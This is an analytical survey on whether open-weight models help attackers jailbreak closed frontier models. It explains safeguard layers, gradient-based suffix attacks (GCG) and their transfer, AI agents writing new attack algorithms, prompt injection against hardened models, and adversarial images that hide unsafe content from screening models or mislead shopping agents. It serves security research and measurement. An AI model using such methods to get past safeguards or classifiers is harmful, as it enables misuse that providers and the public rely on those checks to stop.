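# Do open-weight models help attackers break the safeguards of closed frontier models?

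## Open and hosted models, and how safeguards are attacked

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that uses them to turn one stretch of text into another. Developers publish the weights of some models, so anyone can download these models, run them on owned or rented machines, and change them. These open-weight models include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Developers keep the weights of other models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Every request to these hosted models passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can filter it, log it or cut off the sender.

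The most capable models are hosted, and some of them could help a person build a weapon or break into a network. Providers therefore add safeguards, which attackers try to get past. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak does this for most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. Testers define "universal" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of hosted models by the research group FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

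Attackers might use open-weight models as tools for breaking a closed model's safeguards. Someone who holds a model's weights can inspect and test it without limit, but it is much less clear how much this helps them attack a different model that they can reach only from outside.

### The layers around a hosted model

Refusal training is the innermost layer of safeguards. During training, human or AI raters reward the model for declining harmful requests, which builds the tendency to refuse into its weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls refusal training the first line of defence and judges it too weak to prevent all misuse. Developers of frontier models now routinely add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs.

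OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such screening in unusual detail. A fast classifier scans every conversation and decides only whether the topic is biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. If it flags a conversation, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is generating an answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the output is paused until a further check is complete. Anthropic says it deliberately sets the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block too much. They allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

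An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that counter this by looking for unsafe patterns across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then move the account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it.

The arrangement assumes that attackers need repeated help. OpenAI worries less about one reply slipping past one layer because it expects that anyone building a biological weapon would have to come back many times for troubleshooting, and would meet refusals and bans. That seems plausible for laboratory work, but it holds less well for hacking, where one answer can be enough. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, for example, lets assessors raise the severity of a narrow, unreliable technique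 if it has helped find a single critical flaw in widely deployed software.

### What a download removes

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the provider controlling access to the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines which safeguards remain once the weights are public. A developer can ship classifiers alongside an open-weight model, but the user can choose not to run them. Nobody can monitor conversations centrally, and there are no accounts to ban.

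Open-weight models keep their refusal training when they are released, but a modest amount of further training can remove it, and thousands of text models modified in this way are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that tamper resistance can at best make removing safeguards laborious. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may be a more durable protection. In some experiments, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data produced models that knew much less about it, though at least one other attempt at filtering did not work.

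A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Developers can also improve a hosted model's safeguards after an attack. When a tester reported a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it.

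### Four uses of an open model, and two routes that need none

The first use of an open-weight model is as a source of gradients. A gradient, calculated backwards through the model, estimates how each small change to the input would shift the probability of a given output. With it, an attacker can search for text or image changes that push the model towards compliance, instead of guessing. This is a white-box attack, and it requires the weights. Nobody outside the provider can compute a hosted model's gradients, so the attacker computes them on an open-weight stand-in, called the surrogate, and hopes the resulting attack also works on the hosted model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which are built on the system they target, from transfer attacks, which are built on some other system. The surrogate's usefulness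 therefore depends on transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed on.

Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model, which doesn't require using its gradients. Failed attempts against a hosted model leave traces in logs, and enough of them may get the attacker's account closed, whereas attempts on a downloaded copy stay private. However, the copy has its own refusal training and usually no classifiers, so the attacker may be learning to beat different defences from those of the real target.

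Third, an open-weight model can write the attacks. It composes jailbreak prompts, reads the target's replies and revises the prompts. Hosted models could do this too, and OpenAI trains an internal one, GPT-Red, to test its own products, but hosted models tend to refuse such work. When preparing their tests, Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate harmful requests because proprietary ones frequently refused, and they had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft the requests.

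Finally, the attacker can ask the open model instead of the hosted one. This doesn't break the safeguard, but it may make it irrelevant, depending on how far open models trail closed ones. In a small example from the Fable 5 report, the technique got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 could therefore replace Fable 5 on that task, but so could several older hosted models, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

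Two attack routes involve no open-weight model. The first is a query-only attack, an automated search that learns only from the hosted model's replies or refusals, changing its input slightly each time and keeping the changes that help. Timm and colleagues left such searches out of their tests because each needs a long and expensive loop against the live target, but they note that these searches can be particularly effective on the best-defended models. The second is a prompt written by hand, based on experience or on techniques that people share on forums and in papers.

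### Marginal uplift

Whether open-weight models help attackers is a question about the difference they make. Let $p(r, B)$ be the chance that route $r$ gets the attacker the harmful help within a budget $B$. Let $R$ be all the routes available and $R_0$ those that need no open-weight model. Marginal uplift is then

$$U(B) = \max_{r \in R} p(r, B) - \max_{r \in R_0} p(r, B).$$

The help that open-weight models give an attacker is the attacker's best chance of breaking a closed model's safeguards with them minus the best chance without them, given the same resources. This difference cannot be negative, because an attacker who has an open-weight model can choose not to use it.

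A high transfer rate says little about this quantity. Take two imaginary hosted models, 100 harmful requests and $1,000 to spend on each:

| Target | Best route using an open model | Best route using none | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded model | 80 of 100 answered | 79 of 100 answered | 1 point |
| Strongly guarded model | 12 of 100 answered | 2 of 100 answered | 10 points |

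Open models matter ten times as much in the second row as in the first, even though only the first row's 80% transfer rate, not the second's 12%, would look alarming in a paper. The first row may be close to reality for some products. Timm and colleagues randomly combined known jailbreak techniques, most of them public, and estimate that this finds a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58. Gradients from a surrogate model could hardly improve on that. None of their 1,500 combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so an extra tool has much more room to make a difference there, if any tool does.

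Attackers can also combine methods. Suppose hand-written prompts get 79 requests answered on a $1,000 budget, or 70 on $500. Spending the other $500 on a transfer attack developed on an open-weight model gets 60 answered. If 18 of those 60 are requests that the hand-written prompts missed, the two methods together get 88 answered, nine more than spending the full budget on hand-written prompts, even though the transfer attack is the weaker method. Few experiments report which requests each method succeeded on, so this kind of uplift is easy to miss.

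The attacker's budget must include time, skill and the number of accounts the attacker can lose, as well as money. The privacy of a practice target affects only the number of accounts.

Anthropic's draft severity scale uses the same comparison. It scores a jailbreak's "capability gain" by how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The scale's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when (by assumption) nothing else could, would rate as severe. The same feat would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The score falls because the tools already available to attackers have improved, and each capable open-weight release improves them further.

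### Why attack success rates from different papers do not compare

Most of the evidence is reported as attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests, or sometimes of individual attempts, that a judge counts as answered. Subtracting one paper's rate from another's usually doesn't work as an estimate of marginal uplift.

The worst problem is how replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model asked whether the replies were specific and convincing, which moved the attack from first place to last. Of 50 final replies the researchers read from one model, 31 just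 translated the request back into English.

Better judges still disagree about which replies are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checks automated judges against human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task flagged 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general language models raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

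Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected score is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Timm and colleagues validated their judge fairly carefully and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those error rates, a model that is actually jailbroken in 1% of attempts would score about 3%, and three in four of the counted successes would be mistakes. Even a good judge therefore gives unreliable estimates for well-defended models, because attacks on them rarely succeed.

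An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attempt that works with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method beat a gradient-based attack by 89% to 31%, but the first method was scored on the best of 392 replies per request and the gradient-based attack on only one. They also put unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. In another team's study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though under a different judge. Repetition can therefore rival more sophisticated attacks, at least on an old model that nobody is monitoring. On a hosted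 model, repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to notice.

Request sets also differ, and some contain few harmful requests. In one set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, models answered between 31% and 52% without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

Lastly, a rate may describe the model alone or the full service with its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a pre-release announcement, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, on prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the same collection. Yet FAR.AI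 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model through the ordinary commercial interface, with whatever defences OpenAI had running. The attack prompts also differed, so the classifiers alone don't explain the gap. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two results would badly misjudge how hard GPT-5.6 Sol is to break.

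## Transfer experiments with machine-optimised text

In the text version of a white-box attack, the attacker adds a string, called a suffix or a trigger, to the end of an otherwise unchanged harmful request. An automated search picks the string, which often looks like gibberish, because it makes the model more likely to comply.

### What the search optimises

The search cannot aim at the harmful answer itself, because the attacker doesn't have that answer and many different answers would do. It aims at the first few words of the reply instead. A model that has begun by agreeing to help usually goes on to help. Take harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$, an agreeable opening $y_i$ for each, and one or more surrogate models $m$. The attacker looks for the suffix $s$ that solves

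$$\min_{s} \; -\sum_{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_m(y_i \mid x_i, s),$$

where $p_m(y_i \mid x_i, s)$ is the probability that model $m$ starts its reply with $y_i$ after reading $x_i$ followed by $s$. Summing over requests favours a suffix that works on many of them, and summing over models favours one that doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model.

There are too many possible suffixes to try them all, so the search uses the surrogates' gradients to choose which changes to test. The attacker then sends the finished suffix to the hosted model.

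The formula doesn't include the hosted model, so the attack can transfer only if the models resemble each other. They often do, because developers train them on overlapping text and teach them similar refusals. Inside a model, refusing corresponds roughly to one direction in its internal activity. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes tended to transfer better when they pushed the activity further from that direction. If two models represent refusal similarly, a suffix that suppresses it in one may also suppress it in the other.

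### The 2023 result

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the attack that most later work builds on, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. Their surrogates were Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They optimised three suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tried them on 388 others. In the text of the paper, the share of requests answered is 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The paper's results table gives somewhat lower figures for the two OpenAI models, and also shows where the high rates come from:

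| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The headline rates, in the bottom row, count a request as answered if any of four suffixes works: the three originals and a long one made by joining them. Each original suffix alone got fewer than half the requests answered on every hosted model. Trying all four helps because they fail on different requests. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the rate on GPT-3.5 and, by a large margin, on Claude 1, but lowered it on GPT-4. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies per suffix and counted a success if any of them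 answered the request.

Vicuna was an unusually good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained much of the gap in attack success between OpenAI's models and Claude 2, whose chat interface also seemed to have a content filter. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, even as the suffix kept fitting the surrogates better, probably because the later steps exploited quirks that the hosted models did not share.

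Suffixes made with the surrogate models were enough to get most requests past GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request it had still refused, and nearly all of these worked. The surrogates' marginal uplift depends on how far the same person would have got without any suffix, which is unknown.

### More models, less transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the attack on 13 open models. They made three suffixes with each of the same three combinations of surrogate models, then measured how many more requests a model answered with the suffix than without it. They used a harm classifier to judge the replies, whereas the 2023 team had looked for refusal phrases. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta.

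The peer-reviewed version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), reports gains close to zero for all six models trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements that one reply is better than another. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B failed on the larger Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. Suffixes transferred more often to models, such as Vicuna, that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. The 2023 surrogates therefore had a weak kind of safety training, as did some of the open models on which their suffixes worked.

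Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 reported in 2023 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. Most of their searches also ran more than three times as long as the original team's, which may have reduced transfer. That can't be the whole explanation, because they still found no transfer to Llama-2-7B when they repeated the original set-up at its original length. Two other automated attacks, which rank candidates by the surrogate's probabilities instead of using its gradients, transferred just as unreliably.

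Reported rates vary widely even for a single target. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, reports 98%. The attack in the first study was weak even without transfer, succeeding only 9% of the time when aimed directly at Llama-2.

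Newer open models can be hard to break even for someone who has their weights. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against transfer, reports that direct GCG attacks succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model but 5% on Llama-3-8B. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested direct GCG attacks on three open models. With GPT-4o as judge, the attacks succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% for gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion. On gpt-oss-20b, the success rate was higher for harmful code requests, at 12.3%.

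Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models also differ in developer and training, and the researchers kept the search short to save computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of size by comparing three sizes of the same Qwen2.5 model. Going from half a billion parameters to seven billion cut GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% and raised the computation needed to break half the requests about twentyfold. Greater size therefore makes the attack harder, but it probably accounts for only part of the fall to 4%.

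### Search algorithms written by AI agents

Some of the difficulty lay in the search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods and a fixed amount of computation. The agents then worked in a loop that could run without a human, writing, testing and revising new algorithms to produce suffixes rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

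The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier label a harmful request as safe. The best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier algorithm. A second, independent run of the agents produced an algorithm that reached 75%. One of the earlier methods, from *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), had scored 100% on three older open chat models but scored only 30% against this classifier.

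The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model whose developers had hardened it against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document or web page override the user's. The agents had developed their algorithms on other, smaller models. The best algorithm forced the hardened model to print a word of the attacker's choosing in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

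Both targets were open-weight. Only the algorithm carried over from the small models to the large one, and it still had to compute new suffixes from Meta-SecAlign's gradients to attack that model. *Claudini* states explicitly that its methods need access to the target's gradients and are not a major advance in jailbreak strength. An outsider has no such access to GPT-6 Astra and so cannot run them on it.

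Evidence is mixed on whether an attacker can improve transfer by running a better optimiser on a surrogate. Xu and colleagues report that their improved optimiser transfers better than older ones. But I-GCG, the strongest of the earlier methods against OpenAI's safeguard classifier, did much worse than plain GCG after transfer in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (37% against 98% on GPT-3.5, and 3% against 13% on GPT-4o). I-GCG was also weaker on Vicuna in that comparison, so the implementation may partly explain the gap. Still, the 2023 finding that long searches hurt transfer gives some reason to expect this result, because a stronger optimiser may only get better at exploiting the surrogate.

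The agent that writes the optimiser can itself be an open-weight model. Algorithms written by Kimi K2.6 did as well as those written by Claude Opus 4.6 on the 70-billion-parameter target, and slightly better on an 8-billion-parameter version (92% against 84%). The agents mostly recombined ideas from the library of published methods, and Opus did far worse when it started without the library, but an attacker could collect the same methods.

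### Newer hosted models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives the clearest picture of how transfer has changed, because it tests one attack on several generations of models. GCG suffixes succeeded on a single try for 98% of requests to GPT-3.5, 13% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated tries added at most two or three percentage points. The exception in the same comparison was an attack called "Adaptive", which succeeded on 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on the first try and 44% with repeated tries. The name matches a published attack that combines a hand-written template with an automated search. If it is the same attack, the template may account for much of its success.

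In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) report a much higher success rate for gibberish suffixes on GPT-4o. They took 1,686 suffixes that others had optimised on three small open models and trained a generator to produce more like them, with almost no computation per suffix. When they tried 100 generated suffixes on each request, at least one worked for 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. An earlier generator's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% with suffixes from one surrogate model to 22% with suffixes from three, so variety among surrogates seems to matter a good deal.

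The 45% success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%. Even if the attack never worked, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would report success on about 39% of requests after 100 independent tries. Human raters found most of the successes they read relevant and harmful, but they read only 20, all from the open model Mistral-7B. On a hosted service, the attacker would also have to send up to 100 pieces of gibberish for each request, which would probably attract attention.

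*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is the most direct test on more recent hosted models. It optimised suffixes on the open Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. Success was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes optimised for many tasks at once reached 7.7%. Success on the larger Qwen3-32B was 25% to 36%. The low rates probably reflect the resistance of the models themselves, because a classifier that looks for dangerous biology or hacking would have had little reason to block these prompt injections.

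This experiment used a single small surrogate and the standard 2023 attack, not one of the new algorithms from *Claudini*. The stronger transfer within the Qwen family also suggests that an attacker might do better with a surrogate from the same developer as the target, and OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models. That is only a guess, since attacks did not transfer between the two Llama-2 models at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 15% transfer to Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one. But it's unclear whether the suffixes crossed between families, because the surrogate is a Tulu model in the paper's text and a small Qwen model in its results table.

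*Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on a model largely stopped working on a lightly retrained copy of it. *Snare* proposes a defence, so its retraining may disrupt suffixes more than a routine update would. Still, providers update hosted models often, and a suffix that works on one version may not work on the next.

### Predicting success in advance

Attackers can lose their accounts after failed attempts, so it would help them to know beforehand which jailbreaks will transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this using 20 open models and 10,329 prompts covering 33 kinds of jailbreak. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness score of ten replies. For every pair of models, they tested how well a prompt's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other.

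An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers measured similarity by giving both models the same harmless prompts and checking whether both represented the same prompts as close together.

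An attacker can measure a jailbreak's strength on a surrogate, but not the surrogate's similarity to a hosted model, because that requires access to both models' internal activity. The attacker could still try to increase the similarity without measuring it. Angell and colleagues found that training a surrogate on a target's harmless answers made attacks transfer better, which fits the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But their targets were all open models, so they could check the similarity afterwards. An attacker facing a hosted model would have to send it attacks to find out whether the training had worked.

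The kind of jailbreak is a rougher guide to whether it will transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the published version of the study, found that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transfer far more often than ones that hide the request in a cipher. Its explanation is that models share an understanding of ordinary language but not of odd encodings. If that is right, gibberish suffixes may also transfer relatively poorly, though this comparison doesn't test that directly.

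### Suffixes against classifiers

A suffix that transfers to a hosted model may still have to get past the classifiers around it, and the attack's design doesn't help much with this. The suffix leaves the harmful request readable, so a classifier that checks the input receives the whole request followed by some gibberish. Filters can also look for the gibberish itself. A classifier that checks only the output receives the harmful answer without the suffix, and the formula above covers at most the first few words of that answer.

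If a suffix got past the model's refusals on 2% of requests and past an input classifier on 10%, it would get past both on 0.2% of requests, assuming the two outcomes were independent. The outcomes could well be correlated, but the attacker needs both, so the combined rate can't exceed 2%, the lower of the two rates.

Zou and colleagues doubted that such filters would help. They pointed out that in image recognition, attackers had beaten every detector by attacking the detector and the model together. But this is much easier for attackers who can compute gradients through the detector, as they could in the attack that had an 80% success rate against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. If a company screens requests with a downloadable classifier, attackers can compute the gradients for that layer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their production classifiers private, and none of these experiments tested whether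 a suffix optimised on an open classifier also fools a private one.

Transfer experiments can show that a hosted system is weak much more reliably than they can show that it is strong. If a suffix from an open surrogate gets a harmful answer through the ordinary service, every safeguard that was running has failed. If the suffix doesn't work, the cause could be refusal training, a classifier, or a patch against that particular suffix. Meade and colleagues gave this uncertainty as their reason for drawing few conclusions from their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2023 team had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected its examples to stop working.

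An average rate is also a poor guide to the best suffix that someone might find. Meade and colleagues note that suffixes able to transfer to well-trained models may exist, even though the searches don't find them reliably. An attacker who found one could share it for others to use, at least until the provider noticed. The searches so far have also used small surrogates, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters for the 2023 result, the suffix generator and the prompt-injection test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 are far larger and closer in ability to the hosted models. They might resemble those models more, but each step of the search would also take far more compute.

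## Transfer experiments with altered images

Most leading hosted models accept images as well as text, and gradient search is far better suited to images. A text search has to replace one word fragment with another, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of each replacement. In an image, an attacker can adjust each colour value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and can change hundreds of thousands of values at once without a person noticing.

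Attackers alter images for two different goals. One is to make the model misdescribe the image, for example by describing a picture of a butterfly as a man asleep among cats. The other is to get help the model would normally refuse, by attaching an altered image to a harmful typed request. Papers report both as attack success rates on "multimodal" models, so readers can easily mistake a high rate of misdescription for evidence that altered images also stop models from refusing.

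### Making a model misdescribe a picture

The surrogates for misperception are usually image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The most common is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. Take a picture $x$, a target picture $x^*$ that the attacker wants the model to see instead, and open encoders $f_m$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

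$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_m \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x^*)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every colour value } i,$$

where the cosine is 1 if the encoder represents both pictures in the same way. As with text suffixes, the hosted model appears nowhere in the formula.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the strongest broad test of this idea. Its method, O-Attack, uses three open CLIP encoders. Earlier attacks matched only the encoder's final output, whereas O-Attack matches several of its late layers, adds written descriptions of both pictures, and penalises changes that work on one encoder but not the others. It succeeded on 77.1% of pictures, averaged over ten models that the researchers call commercial, though several of these, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, are open-weight models accessed through an online service.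 The average is 81% on the four closed models in the table below, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's largest.

Nie and colleagues also ran six earlier attacks on the same models:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack (2025) | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
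| COA (2025) | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack (2025) | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack (2025) | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 (2026) | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| MPCAttack (2026) | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| O-Attack (2026) | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 85.7% | 77.1% |

The judge scored the two weakest attacks the same way as the others and almost never marked them as successful, so it can't be mislabeling many failures as successes. This makes the success rates here much better supported than most text jailbreak rates.

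The table also shows that attacks become less effective against newer models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, reported success above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but the same method succeeded only 29% of the time on GPT-5.4. Newer attacks have higher success rates. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), did somewhat better than M-Attack with the same three encoders. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced M-Attack-V2, reports 60–61% on its hardest targets, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nie and colleagues measured only 46.5% for M-Attack-V2 on the older GPT-5.4, so the choice of pictures and the exact version of the attack probably affect the results a good deal.

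An attacker can make an O-Attack picture in about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, without querying the target. With a single encoder, the average success rate over six models was still 60%, compared with 81% with all three. Extra reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5, on which O-Attack succeeded for 64% of pictures with reasoning off and 70% with high reasoning effort.

### How close a match counts as success

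Nie and colleagues scored each attack by having the target model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

Many successes therefore only loosely match the target image. When the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, Claude described three sheep peering out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Other models called some of the altered pictures surreal or digitally manipulated. Success rates fall steadily as the threshold for success rises, and for many models they approach zero at the strictest thresholds.

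M-Attack's success rate shows a similar decline as the criterion for success gets stricter. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* counts how many of the target picture's keywords appear in the model's description, and applies three increasingly strict cut-offs. In one of its tests, success fell from 70% to 43% to 14% on GPT-4o, from 65% to 46% to 5% on Gemini 2.0, and from 23% to 16% to 3% on Claude 3.5.

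Success also depends on how much the attacker may alter the image. Halving the permitted change cut O-Attack's average success rate on six models from 81% to 48%, and its success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 80% to 25%. With a much smaller change, every attack tested in the M-Attack-V2 paper was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Mislabelled content and misled agents

A loose match is enough to hide unsafe content. Nie and colleagues asked two hosted models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Averaged over the four categories, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before alteration and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In one case the model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall. A website that relies on such a model to screen uploads would let most of the altered pictures through.

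Altered images can also target agents that act on what they see. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) altered pictures so that shopping agents would ignore a price limit. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 13% or 16% with one open surrogate model, depending on which was used, 41% with those two together and 45% with four. The attack relied partly on peculiarities of CLIP, since its success rate in a preliminary test fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% and 39% on two encoders of other kinds. Fooling an agent may also need more precision than fooling a content filter, because the agent has to take one particular wrong action.

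In both cases, the attacker usually posts a picture for another person's model to read, so the account that the provider could ban belongs to the victim.

Making a model misread an image doesn't give an attacker instructions for a weapon. It breaks a safeguard only if the safeguard works by checking images. Even then, an alteration that hides an image's content from a provider's filter will often hide it from the main model too, so the model can't help with it.

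### The search for a transferable image jailbreak

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that make models give forbidden help. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. For each attack, they searched for one image that made a set of harmful answers more likely, then tested it with new harmful requests on the attacked model and on others. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

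An image made to jailbreak one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps of the search, and it worked across many requests. It had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or language model with the first, and regardless of the other model's safety training. An image made against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no other model.

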